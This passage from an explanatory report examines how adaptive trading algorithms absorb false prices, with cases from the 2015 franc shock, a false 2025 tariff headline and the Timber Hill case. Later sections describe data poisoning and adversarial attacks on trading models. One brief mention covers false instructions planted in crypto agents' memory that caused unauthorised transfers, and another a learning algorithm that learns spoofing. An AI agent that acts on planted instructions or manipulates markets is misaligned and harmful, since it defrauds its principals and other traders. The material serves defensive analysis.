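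*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports this asymmetry in a simulated market where several informed traders used Q-learning, the updating rule in the example. When random orders from other traders caused a large loss, the program gave its current strategy a very low value and seldom tried it again, so the value stayed too low. When random orders caused a large gain, the program kept using the strategy and the inflated value came down. The bias was strongest against aggressive strategies, because their results are more volatile, and the programs ended up trading too cautiously. With a high level of random trading, almost all of the 1,000 simulated sessions finished this way. A higher forgetting rate made the bias stronger.

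The shocks in that simulation were part of ordinary trading and recurred throughout, so it doesn't show how much one false episode would change a program that has already learned from years of data. The simulation also concerns reinforcement learning, which was rare in practice when the AFM looked for it in 2022. That has begun to change. Dou and colleagues note that the American securities regulator has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning.

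A small learning rate does not reliably protect an algorithm from extreme rewards. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) simulated temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, with rewards so prone to extremes that their variance is infinite. Even with a small learning rate and averaging over many steps, outliers kept causing very large errors, which did not shrink and sometimes grew during training. Discarding every reward beyond a fixed limit doesn't always work either. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) points out that when genuine rewards can be extreme, a corrupted one is hard to distinguish from a real one. For example, a market maker that loses 10 on a share in one second may be unable to tell whether the price was false.

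## Can the algorithm tell a false price from a real change in value?

An algorithm that sees only prices usually can't tell the difference at first. A fall from 100 to 90 can look the same in the price data whether a data feed has broken or the company has lost its largest customer. When the data are identical, the algorithm must respond in the same way, so any setting that makes it ignore the false fall will also make it ignore the beginning of the real one.

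An algorithm can easily detect a price change from a few reported trades, but it takes much longer to judge whether the change will last, because the information it needs may not be in the prices yet.

### Detection takes a few prints

The classic tool for noticing a change is the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The program needs a description of how prices scatter before the change and another of how they would scatter after it. At each print it updates a running total:

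new total = max(0, old total + ln(likelihood after the change / likelihood before it))

Ordinary trades lower the total, but never below zero. Trades that fit the changed market better than the ordinary one increase it, and the program raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the change is a fall of three standard deviations and prints are normally distributed. A print z standard deviations below the old baseline then adds 3z − 4.5 to the total. A print at the old baseline subtracts 4.5, so a total already at its floor of zero stays there. The first print at the new level raises the total to 4.5, and the next three raise it to 9, 13.5 and 18.

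A low threshold gives a fast alarm and many false ones. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, put this trade-off into mathematical form. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out, the designer first fixes γ (gamma), the smallest acceptable average number of observations before a false alarm. The aim is then to minimise the average delay after a real change, in the worst case over when the change comes and what the data looked like beforehand. When false alarms are rare, no test can have a delay much shorter than

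ln γ / I

where I is the average evidence that one print supplies after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in the output of language models, explains the formula as a budget: the test must collect ln γ units of evidence and gets I units per observation. CUSUM reaches the limit. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that it is exactly optimal for Lorden's problem at every value of γ.

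For a shift of d standard deviations in normally distributed prints, I is d²/2, or 4.5 when d is three. With one false alarm per million prints, ln γ is 13.8 and the delay is about three prints. Allowing only one false alarm per billion raises the delay to 4.6 prints. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 110 prints to detect, even at one false alarm per million. In the three prints needed to detect the larger shift, a weighted mean with a learning rate of 0.01 closes only 3% of the gap, so the program can detect the change long before the mean absorbs it.

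The formula is harder to apply in real markets, where prices make large moves more often than a bell curve predicts and the program doesn't know the size of the shift in advance. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes later versions of CUSUM that estimate the size as they go. Outliers are harder to handle. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, point out that CUSUM-type methods implicitly assume bell-curve noise and can report far too many changes when the data contain outliers.

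### Judging whether the change will last takes minutes

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a price fall is false equal the odds before the data arrived, multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability if the fall is false to their probability if it is real. If a trade at 90 is equally likely in both cases, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. They still depend only on how often similar falls have turned out to be false.

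Time adds some evidence, because false prices tend to end. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all such falls are false, that false ones last three minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, and that real ones never reverse. After three minutes at 90, the probability that the fall is false has dropped from 50% to 27%, and it takes nearly nine minutes to get below 5%. By contrast, at twenty prints a second, CUSUM needs about 0.15 seconds to detect a shift of three standard deviations. Faster trading speeds up detection but not this judgement, which depends on how long the price stays at 90.

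### Gates and caps

Suppose the algorithm excludes any trade price more than three standard deviations from the baseline when it updates. With a baseline of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.10, it excludes every trade at 90, so neither value changes and the alarm keeps sounding.

If the fall is real, the same gate stops the program from learning the new price. Its baseline stays at 100 for as long as the price stays far from it. Fearnhead and Rigaill describe a similar problem in one family of statistical tests, where each observation contributes evidence according to its distance from the estimated level. If the designer sets the test to ignore observations beyond a certain distance, it can detect a small change but miss a very large one.

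The obvious fix is a time-out, which makes the program accept prices and reset its baseline once they have stayed outside the gate for two minutes. But this lets the program absorb false prices again. If a false fall lasts three minutes, the program resets its baseline one minute before the price recovers, and the gate then rejects the correct price for two minutes. The baseline is wrong for three minutes, as long as the price was, but starting two minutes later.

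A gentler method follows the statistician Peter Huber, whose loss function lets an observation's influence grow with its distance from the estimate up to a limit, then holds it constant. If the program caps the gap at 0.30, each print moves the baseline by at most 0.003 at a learning rate of 0.01. Three minutes at 90, at one print a second, lower the baseline from 100 to only 99.46. The program never locks out a new price level permanently, but the baseline takes 50 minutes to cover nine-tenths of a real fall to 90. The cap must be a fixed amount or depend on a volatility estimate that is protected from false prints. If it is a multiple of the ordinary running standard deviation, the first false print widens it tenfold.

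A program that looks for changepoints can mistake an extreme price for a real change even when each observation's pull is capped. Fearnhead and Rigaill study methods that divide a series into segments, with a penalty for each new changepoint and a loss for each observation that fits badly. They prove that under Huber's rule an extreme enough outlier still gets its own segment, because the loss it would cause in any other segment has no upper limit. They recommend capping the loss itself. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) describes a detector for live data that uses such a loss.

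Because the loss is bounded, the method can recognize a change in value only if it lasts long enough. If one observation can add at most K to the loss and each new changepoint adds a penalty of β, a new segment can reduce the total only if it holds more than β/K observations. The method therefore treats a shorter real change as a string of outliers, and can accept a longer cluster of errors at similar values as a real change. If β/K is 120, the threshold is two minutes at one print a second and six seconds at twenty.

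Using duration to separate errors from real changes can work very well where errors are reliably brief. Fearnhead and Rigaill use measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, which jump when the rock changes and drop very low for short periods when the probe malfunctions. A broken price feed produces much the same pattern. But rock layers don't get thinner when the probe malfunctions, and nothing in a market guarantees that real regimes last longer than false ones.

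### Changepoint detectors that keep several explanations

In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) describe a program that assigns a probability to every possible run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint, instead of committing to one. With each observation, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The designer must choose the hazard rate, the chance of a change at any given step, in advance. Adams and MacKay set it to 1/250 for daily Dow Jones returns from 1972 to 1975, or about one expected change per trading year.

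Suppose a program has a settled baseline of 100.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, uses a hazard rate of 1/250, and is built to expect new price levels within roughly 5 of the old one. A print at 100.50 is five standard deviations out and raises the probability of a change from 0.4% to 96%. If the next print is back at 100.00, the probability of the old baseline rises back to 97%. The program can recover this way only because it kept the old baseline as a possible explanation after the bad print.

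After a second print at 100.50, the old baseline's probability falls to about one in four million. To save computing time, Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the longest run lengths once their combined probability is below a threshold such as one in ten thousand. A program that does so has now deleted its record of the 100.00 baseline. A lower hazard rate delays the switch to the new baseline by only one print. If the rate is set to one change per 23,400 prints (one trading day at a print a second), the first print at 100.50 raises the probability of a change to only 19%, but the second makes it nearly certain.

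Adams and MacKay tested their detector on the same borehole measurements, and it tracked the changes of rock well. However, Fearnhead and Rigaill point out that this analysis, like most others, used a version of the data with the probe's malfunctions already removed. The test therefore didn't show whether the detector could tell a malfunction from a real change of rock.

Later detectors deal with outliers directly. In standard Bayesian updating, an observation has more influence the further it lies from the expected value. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018), which introduced the first robust version of the method, uses a rule under which influence rises with distance up to a point and then declines. A setting called β controls how far from the expected value data must lie before the program begins to treat them as outliers. Altamirano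 and colleagues achieved similar protection more than ten times faster, which matters for high-frequency data. They tested their detector on the plunge of April 2013, but that plunge reversed, so the test can't show how long the detector would keep treating a lasting move as outliers.

### Two baselines at different speeds

A program can also compare two baselines, for example a fast one with a learning rate of 0.05 and a slow one with a rate of 0.0005. After a fall to 90, the fast baseline covers nine-tenths of the distance in 45 prints, while the slow one needs about 4,600. A wide gap between them means that the market has moved and that it is still unclear whether the change in value is real. The program can trade less until the gap closes, but the gap doesn't show which baseline is right.

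The slow baseline needs a half-life set in minutes. If the half-life is set in number of trades instead, the baseline ends a three-minute false fall at 99.14 when there is one trade per second, but at 91.65 when there are twenty.

The table shows the drawback of each remedy for the same share, at one print a second. The capped update and the gates use a fixed standard deviation of 0.10.

| Rule | Baseline after a false three-minute fall to 90 | Time to absorb nine-tenths of a real fall to 90 |
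|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, learning rate 0.01 | 91.64 | about 4 minutes |
| Weighted mean, learning rate 0.0005 | 99.14 | 77 minutes |
| Update capped at three standard deviations | 99.46 | 50 minutes |
| Gate with a two-minute time-out | 90.00 | 2 minutes |
| Gate without a time-out | 100.00 | never |

Better engineering can improve some of these numbers, but it cannot make an algorithm do well in both columns from the first trade, because the data are the same in both cases for the first three minutes.

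### Evidence from outside the price series

The program has to get new information from another source, such as a future on the same index, shares in similar companies, the same share on another exchange, or the news. These outside references probably work best when a single data feed is wrong. If one feed shows 90 while another exchange keeps trading the share at 100, the program can flag the feed as suspect within milliseconds.

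Checks against other prices are weaker when those prices influence one another. In *Information Flows* (2016), Björn Hagströmer and Menkveld traced how information about the euro–franc exchange rate moved between EBS, a large electronic platform for currency dealers, and the quotes of individual dealers. It passed from EBS to the dealers within 100 milliseconds, but not in the other direction. A dealer's quote that agrees with EBS a second later may therefore be a copy of it. Dealers' quotes were still useful, because the large dealers together were more informative than EBS.

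Copied news reports can badly mislead a program that counts them as independent evidence. Suppose a rumour has a 5% chance of being true, and a news service is ten times as likely to carry it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 34%. A second, independent report would raise it to 84%, but if the second service only repeated the first, the chance is still 34%.

### The Swiss franc, 15 January 2015

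From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank held the euro at or above 1.20 francs by promising to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. It repeated this commitment in December 2014, and a board member called the floor the cornerstone of Swiss monetary policy three days before it ended. The bank's chairman, Jordan (2015), then announced that the bank was abandoning the floor with immediate effect. In *A new chapter in monetary policy implementation*, Moser (2015) explained on the bank's behalf that the exit had to be sudden and unexpected to work. Any outside reference that relied on official statements would therefore have wrongly indicated that the floor would hold.

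*Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses EBS records to reconstruct 15 January 2015, when the Swiss National Bank abandoned its floor of 1.20 francs per euro. At 9:29:45 GMT, more than 450 million euros' worth of buy orders, presumably the central bank's own, disappeared from the order book. The announcement came at 9:30:00, and the rate fell through 1.20 at 9:30:44. At moments during the next minute, nobody was bidding for euros. An empty order book often signals a false price, but here it accompanied a real change in value.

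Reports differ on the euro's low against the franc. Graham's early dispatch, *Swiss franc jumps 30 percent after Swiss National Bank dumps euro ceiling* (2015), put it at 0.8052 francs. Reuters' later *Swatch Group CEO says SNB action is a tsunami for Switzerland* (2015) gave 0.8500 and a rebound to about 1.02, and FX Markets' *Swiss franc uncapped, one year on* (2016) gave 0.8517. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2015) reported that the franc rose by as much as 40% during the day but was only 14% up by early February, which implies a rate of about 1.05.

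The old baseline was too high by about 0.15, and the lowest price was too low by about 0.20. A program that kept the old baseline and one that immediately adopted the lowest price as its new baseline would both have been badly wrong, by similar amounts. Part of the fall reflected a real change in value and the rest was a false price, so classifying the whole fall as one or the other would have been a mistake.

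A gate without a time-out would have kept the baseline near 1.20 for weeks. A five-minute time-out would have been hardly better, because the gate would have opened at about 9:35:44, and Breedon and colleagues found many of the extreme trades between 9:31 and 9:36. A program that waited until 9:53 would have caught the return of very large buy orders, worth about four billion euros, which they again attribute to the central bank, but nobody could have known in advance to wait 23 minutes.

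That day, an algorithm also had to reject some extreme prices while accepting others. Between 9:32:29 and 9:32:39, five trades went through at 0.0015 francs per euro, which EBS confirmed were traders' errors. At a learning rate of 0.01, those trades would have lowered a baseline of 1.10 by about 0.05, a third of the lasting revaluation. A filter that accepts 0.85 but rejects 0.0015 is easy to design only in hindsight, and errors at 0.70 would have been much harder to exclude.

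Programs also lacked their usual market references, because futures trading in Chicago had stopped and trading between dealers outside the platforms had largely disappeared. They could still calculate a euro–franc rate from the dollar's rates against both currencies, but Breedon and colleagues checked that relation every 100 milliseconds and found by far the largest and most frequent discrepancies on the day itself.

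The announcement was the only reference that showed the change in value was real. A program able to read it could have determined, 44 seconds before the break, that the old floor was permanently gone, but not what the new level would be. Breedon and colleagues found that human traders, who had previously contributed little to finding the efficient euro–franc rate, became the largest contributors among the trader groups, while the influence of the proprietary algorithms almost disappeared. They suggest that people may be better at interpreting unusual situations, such as a central bank's return to the market, but leave the reason open. Their data do not show which algorithms, if any, were learning.

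### The tariff report, 7 April 2025

The false report of a tariff pause is a harder test of whether news can serve as a reference. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites Dow Jones Market Data showing that the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. New York time and had lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. The X account that spread the claim most widely did not post it until about 10:13, after the rise had begun.

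A program looking for confirmation of the price rise would have found it in related instruments and in the news, but the news reports were partly a result of the rise. The main American share indices rose together, the television channel CNBC showed the claim on screen, and Reuters published it. The Reuters withdrawal notice, reproduced in TheWrap's *Reuters Retracts Bogus Report That Trump Was Considering Tariffs Pause*, shows that Reuters had taken the claim from CNBC, so the two reports amounted to one source. CNBC told NBC News that it had aired the unconfirmed claim while "chasing the news of the market moves".

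Only the White House could know whether the story was true. PolitiFact puts CNBC's report of the White House denial at 10:33, with a post from a White House account by 10:38. That is 25 minutes after the rise began, or 1,500 prints at one a second, more than enough for a weighted mean with a learning rate of 0.01 to absorb the new level almost completely. A program with a five-minute time-out would have accepted the false price. A half-hour time-out would have prevented that, but on the day the franc jumped it would have kept the program at 1.20 until after ten o'clock.

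The denial did not bring the index back to its level before the rumour. It closed 0.2% down, slightly closer to its peak that morning. Other news and trading also moved prices that afternoon, so the close does not measure what the rumour was worth. Still, a program that had reverted to the pre-rumour price would have been further from the closing price than one that had accepted the peak price.

Two days later, on 9 April, Trump announced a real 90-day tariff pause for most countries, and shares jumped again. A program that had learned from Monday's false headline to bet against such news would have bet the wrong way on Wednesday.

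## What trades does it make once its baseline is wrong?

A program with a wrong baseline keeps following its trading rule, so the damage depends on the rule. A strategy that bets on prices returning to normal sells its shares at the bottom and then sells short as the price recovers. A market maker may offer shares far too cheaply. If position sizes and safety limits come from the same learned statistics, they will be wrong too. Anyone who can predict the program's updates can profit from those updates.

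The dollar figures below continue the example of the share that falls from 100 to 90 for three minutes. Unless stated otherwise, the program in this example pays no fees and can trade at the latest price without moving it.

### Betting on a return to normal

Suppose a program holds 100 shares for every dollar the price is below its baseline. For every dollar the price is above the baseline, it sells short 100 shares, which means it sells borrowed shares and buys them back later. The price starts at the baseline, so the program holds nothing at first.

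| Moment | Price | Baseline | Trade | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First print at 90 | 90 | 100.00 | buys 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One minute later | 90 | 95.47 | has sold 453 | 547 |
| End of the three minutes | 90 | 91.64 | has sold 383 more | 164 |
| First print back at 100 | 100 | 91.64 | sells 1,000 | 836 short |
| Ten minutes later | 100 | 99.98 | has bought 834 | 2 short |

The program's first purchase was good, but its baseline then fell, so it sold 836 of the shares at the price it had paid. The remaining 164 gained $10 each, for a profit of about $1,640. With a baseline fixed at 100, it would have kept all 1,000 shares and earned $10,000.

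The short position is the more dangerous part. If the price jumps from 100 to 103 right after the recovery, the program loses about $2,500 on the 836 shares it is short, which is more than it earned in the whole episode. A program with a fixed baseline would have no position at the time of the jump.

The trades also affect the rest of the market. The first purchase supports the falling price, but the 836 shares sold at 90 add supply when buyers may be scarce, and the 1,000 sold at 100 work against the recovery.

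### When adapting is the better choice

If the fall is real, selling the shares is sensible. Suppose the price drops from 90 to 80 after the three minutes instead of recovering. The program with the fixed baseline loses $10,000 on its 1,000 shares, and the adaptive one loses $1,640 on its 164. Adapting has cut both potential gains and potential losses to about a sixth, so whether it helps depends on which way the price goes next.

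The adaptive baseline has an equally clear advantage in a slow decline. If the price slides evenly from 100 to 90 over 1,000 prints, the program with the fixed baseline keeps buying on the way down and loses about $5,000. The adaptive baseline stays about a dollar behind the price, so the program using it never holds much more than 100 shares and loses about $900.

A trend-following strategy bets that moves will continue, so it takes the opposite positions. It sells 1,000 shares short at 90, buys back 836 at the same price as its baseline falls, and loses $1,640 on the rest when the price recovers. With a fixed baseline it would have lost $10,000. Learning the false price quickly limits this strategy's loss, but in a real fall to 80 it would cut the profit from $10,000 to $1,640. In a false fall, a learning rate that suits one strategy hurts the other. The trend follower harms the market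 at the start, when it sells 1,000 shares into the fall.

### Selling too cheaply

For a market maker that quotes around the current price, the error is in a slower-moving estimate, such as the fund's learned discount to the futures contract, which the false prints raised from 0.30 to 8.66. With the futures contract at 100.30, the program values the fund at 91.64 instead of 100.00 and offers shares near that price. It loses $8.36 on each share it sells at 91.64 when others would pay 100. If it normally earns two cents a share, that loss equals its earnings on 418 shares.

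The market maker doesn't always take this loss. On an exchange, its order to sell at 91.64 trades at 100 if a bid at 100 is already in the book. It loses when its offer is in the book before the higher bids return, or when it quotes directly to clients.

*Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) describes the usual form of this problem, adverse selection. A market maker loses money to traders who know something it doesn't, and makes up the loss through the spread it earns from everyone else. Here, the only thing the better-informed trader needs to know about the fund is that the quote is wrong.

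### Position sizes tied to learned volatility

A common way to control risk is to hold fewer shares when prices move more. Suppose a program sizes its holding so that a move of one standard deviation gains or loses $100. With the usual standard deviation of 0.10, it holds 1,000 shares. The first false print at 90 raises its estimate to 1.00, so the program sells 900 shares at 90 and keeps 100. When the estimate peaks at 5.00, it holds only 20.

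By the time the price recovers, the program has 27 shares. It lost $10,000 on the way down and regains $270, while an investor who did nothing would have lost nothing. Thirteen minutes after the recovery, the program still holds only half its normal position. Even a program with a fixed price baseline would be forced to sell in the same way if it estimated volatility from the false prints.

A market maker responds by widening its spread or ceasing to quote. If it stops quoting whenever its estimated standard deviation exceeds 0.50, it stops at the first false print and resumes more than nine minutes after the price has recovered.

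Exchange rules often allow market makers to stop quoting for part of the day. Wang and colleagues note that the London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of the mandatory period, so they can be absent for up to 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. Deutsche Börse requires them to quote for half of daily trading hours on a monthly average, and suspends the rule in exceptional circumstances.

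Market makers can also profit from withdrawing. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated market makers against an adversary that changed the price trend, the arrival of orders and the volume in the book to reduce their profits. Market makers that could decline to quote, or quote on one side only, earned higher returns, better returns for the risk taken, or both. They rarely used the option, and some quoted up to 99.9% of the time. But volatility was fixed in the simulation, so the results don't show how often a market maker would withdraw if it had learned a false volatility.

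AFM argues the opposite, that better predictions let market makers keep quoting in volatile periods when human traders would have withdrawn. That is plausible when the predictions are good. But after a false episode, market makers that depend on the model could stop quoting instead.

### Limits that move with the baseline

A price collar can stop a program from trading at absurd prices only if the collar's reference price is sound. Suppose the collar blocks any order priced more than 5% from the program's own baseline, which starts at 100. At first it allows prices from 95 to 105 and blocks a sale at 90. After 75 prints at 90, the baseline has fallen far enough for the collar to allow that sale. A collar set at three of the program's own standard deviations would allow it by the twelfth print.

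When the price recovers, the collar runs from about 87 to 96, so it allows sales at 91.64 and blocks purchases at 100, the correct price. A program that is 836 shares short cannot buy them back for almost a minute.

Loss limits can fail in a similar way. If the program values its positions at the baseline, it records the 836 shares it sold short at 100 as worth 91.64 each, a profit of about $7,000. If the price then rises to 103, the program has actually lost about $2,500, but its records still show a profit, so the limit does not trigger. A limit expressed in standard deviations can also loosen, because five standard deviations is normally $0.50 a share but is $18.50 at the moment of recovery.

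These failures all happen because the check and the trading rule use the same estimate, so one error makes both fail. A limit based on an independent reference would not drift with the baseline.

### Learning from its own trades

The calculations so far assumed that the program's trades don't affect the price. In a thin market they do, so the program may learn from price moves that it caused.

Suppose that each 100 shares the trend follower sells lower the price by $0.50 for as long as it keeps the position. Bad news takes the price from $100 to $99. The program sells 100 shares, which lowers the price to $98.50. The gap is now $1.50, so it sells another 50, and the price falls to $98.25. The price eventually settles at $98, with 200 shares sold and half of the fall caused by the program itself. If each 100 shares lowered the price by $1 or more, the price would not settle.

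A program that also estimates how far price moves tend to continue would learn that a $1 fall is followed by another, even though the second fall would not have happened without its own selling. This error would tend to make it trade larger amounts, which would strengthen the effect.

The strategy that bets on recovery can also distort the data it learns from. With the same price impact, a false fall to 90 would at first stop at 93.33, because the program buys 667 shares. As its baseline falls, the program sells those shares and pushes the price down towards 90. In its data, this decline looks like a market steadily revising the value of the share.

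A market maker's own trades can delay its recovery. If every second print is its own sale at its baseline price, those prints don't move the baseline. The baseline then needs about 880 prints instead of 441 to come within 0.10 of the correct price.

Price impact usually fades, and a firm can remove its own trades from the data because it knows which ones they are. Removing other traders' reactions is much harder.

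A learning program may also learn that moving the price is profitable. The AFM gives the example of an algorithm that has to sell and learns that placing buy orders first attracts other buyers and improves its selling price. Placing orders to create a false impression of demand or supply is called spoofing, a form of market manipulation. An algorithm rewarded for better prices can learn to do this without any concept of deception. The AFM presents this as a risk and doesn't report a case.

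### The traders who predicted Timber Hill's algorithm

Other people can also profit from a program's updates. Norway's Supreme Court ruled on two day traders who had separately found the same weakness in an automated market maker run by the broker Timber Hill (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

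The algorithm quoted prices on the Oslo exchange in three thinly traded shares (Hafslund B, Odfjell B and Wilh. Wilhelmsen). After each trade it moved both its buying and selling prices, by as much for a very small trade as for a large one. The traders bought a fairly large block, raised the quotes with smaller purchases, and sold the shares back to the algorithm at the higher prices. They also did the reverse, starting with a sale. A sequence usually took a few minutes, and it worked because few other traders were active in those shares.

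The charges covered 42 instances for one trader and 30 for the other, between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, an average of about 5,500 kroner per instance, and they sometimes lost money. The pattern repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the exchange, which halted trading in Odfjell B on 14 March 2008.

In 2010, the Oslo district court gave the two men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered a total of 270,000 kroner confiscated. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two.

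All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the law against market manipulation, but the majority found, "with doubt", that they were not punishable. Market experts considered the conduct generally accepted, and the traders had acted openly and were too small to do the market much harm. Their trading had also exposed an inefficiency, and Timber Hill then stopped adjusting its prices that way. The majority added that a firm might reasonably accept an imperfect program as a business cost, and they were reluctant to use criminal law to stop others from adapting to such a program.

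The minority replied that the traders had created artificial prices for no purpose except to profit from them. It compared the program with a human market maker, who would soon notice repeated losses of this kind. The program carried on until somebody responsible for it discovered the fault, so the traders could continue for months.

The case is strong evidence that people can exploit a predictable updating rule in a real market. It is weaker evidence about learning algorithms, because the judgment describes a programmed response to each trade, with no indication that the program changed its own parameters. The price moves were also brief and limited to a few small shares.

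### Poisoning a baseline slowly

Computer-security researchers use the term "poisoning" for feeding a learning system false data to change what it learns. A gate that rejects extreme observations doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a patient attacker can keep each false observation within the gate's limits.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much false data an attacker needs. Their detector keeps an average of past observations and raises an alarm when a new one is too far away. In one version the average updates exactly like the weighted mean, with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the size of the detector's memory. If the attacker supplies all the data and every false point lies just inside the gate, the average moves after i points by

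i / n gate widths

where a gate width is the distance from the average to the gate. With a learning rate of 0.01, n is 100, so moving the baseline by five gate widths takes 500 observations. If the detector instead remembers everything it has ever seen, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) gate widths. Starting from 100 observations, the same shift would take more than 14,700 false ones. But that detector would also adapt more and more slowly to real changes.

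The result is much more reassuring when the attacker controls only part of the data. If the attacker supplies a share ν (nu) of the observations, the expected shift can never exceed

ν / (1 − ν) gate widths

however long the attack lasts. With a gate width of $0.30, an attacker who supplies 5% of the observations can move the baseline by less than two cents on average. One who supplies 80% can move it by $1.20.

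This protection depends on the honest data staying centred on the old normal value. Traders react to one another's prices, so some of the honest data in a market may follow the false data, whereas web users don't change their requests when an attacker sends a few odd ones. In a thinly traded share, one person can also account for most of the trades for several minutes, as the Timber Hill case showed.

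Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack with real web traffic. They trained the detector on 250 harmless requests and tried to make it accept 20 kinds of malicious request. The attacker had to replace between 0% and 35% of the training requests, or at most about 88.

An attacker who can watch the program learn has a further advantage, because they can choose each false observation in response to its updates. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper bound on the average damage such an attacker can do. In one test case, they defended a weighted mean by adding random noise. They tuned the noise on ten randomly drawn data distributions and tested it on fifty others, where it performed significantly better than no defence. Their model limits how often false observations occur and how far they may lie from the true mean. The baseline's error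 depends on both. If 5% of prints are false and each is $1 too low, the baseline ends up five cents too low on average, and a lower learning rate only delays the shift.

There is still little research on poisoning live trading models. The directions for future work in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, include attacks on models that learn in real time, such as stock-market predictors, and attacks that add false data gradually. The survey also describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained on a fixed dataset, presumably because later data can dilute the false data.

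Newer work in other fields suggests that neither offline retraining nor a separate monitor fully solves the problem. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) argues that studies of online poisoning don't fully describe what happens when bad data get into the stored data used for offline training. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, examined detectors that warn when malware has changed too much for a classifier to be reliable. Attacks designed for the classifier worked differently on the detector, so a firm can't infer from tests of its trading model that its monitor is safe.

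### Fooling a model without changing what it has learned

An attacker can also alter the model's current inputs just enough to produce a wrong prediction, without changing its weights. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. The error should end soon after the false inputs stop, whereas a poisoned baseline stays wrong until new data correct it.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested this with Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Their models used one minute of data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The researchers then added small orders to the recorded book. For one neural network trading Ford, orders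 worth about $24,000 reduced accuracy from 37% to 7%. Random orders with a budget of more than $2 million reduced it by only three percentage points.

That attack was unrealistic because it required knowledge of the model and of future prices. In a harder test on Ford stock, the researchers prepared a pattern of orders in advance and used it on data and models it had not been designed for. Depending on the model and the pattern, this changed 10% to 40% of the eligible correct predictions to the one the attacker wanted. The added orders made up about 1% of the book, and the patterns resembled spoofing. Nvidia was much harder to attack, probably because its high share price and lower trading volume made small adjustments impossible. The test replayed recorded markets, so other traders could not react to the added orders.

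*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that altered the price feed instead of placing orders. Three neural networks received 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Half of the cases in the test data were rises. Changing the prices by an average of 0.02% made the networks predict a rise more than 92% of the time, while random changes of the same size moved the figure by no more than two percentage points. For a share priced at 100, a 0.02% change is two cents, or a fifth of the normal standard deviation in the running example, so no ordinary gate would reject it.

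A pattern made for one network also worked on the others more than 93% of the time in tests on IBM and Apple shares, probably because the networks processed their inputs the same way. It worked least well in a week of sharp market falls in February 2018. Training a network on altered examples helped only with a large loss of accuracy. When those examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell to about 70%, but the network's accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%.

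These experiments attacked models that were not learning at the time, and none of the models traded real money. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) used such inputs in a simulated order book, where they harmed some participants. The AFM also describes academic work on autonomous cryptocurrency agents that keep messages and records in long-term memory. False instructions placed in that memory continued to influence the agents' behaviour after the original message, including by causing unauthorised transfers.

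The AFM suggests that the EU's ban on market manipulation, which includes "any other behaviour" that sends false signals, may need a new interpretation to cover poisoned datasets. Someone who corrupts the data that trading models use could then be liable even without placing an order.

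## What happens when many algorithms learn from the same prices?

When many algorithms learn from the same prices, each one's trades become data that the others learn from. A fall in the price raises their estimates of volatility, so trading programs sell and market makers offer to buy less. The next sale moves the price further, which raises the estimates again. This loop dies out if the remaining buyers can absorb the selling. Otherwise, it can turn a small fall into a crash. Researchers have simulated parts of this loop, but mostly with traders that follow fixed rules or finish learning before the crash.

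### One round of the loop

Suppose ten firms each run the program described earlier, which sizes its holding in inverse proportion to volatility and holds 1,000 shares at the usual standard deviation of 0.10. Each program estimates the standard deviation from successive price changes with a learning rate of 0.01. The order book can normally absorb 2,000 shares for each dollar the price falls. Market makers use the same volatility estimate and reduce that depth in proportion as the estimate rises.

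An outside seller now pushes the price from 100 to 99.50. The estimated standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.111, and each program cuts its holding to 898 shares. Together they sell about 1,020. The book has thinned to about 1,800 shares per dollar, so their sales lower the price by another $0.57, more than the original fall. All ten programs then add the $0.57 to their data as if it were news about the share, although their own sales caused it.

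In the following rounds, the price falls by $0.59, $0.51, $0.31 and $0.09, and then the selling stops. The outside seller moved the price by $0.50, and the total fall is $2.57.

A firm could easily miss this in testing. One such program on its own would add only about six cents to the original fall.

### When the loop grows and when it dies out

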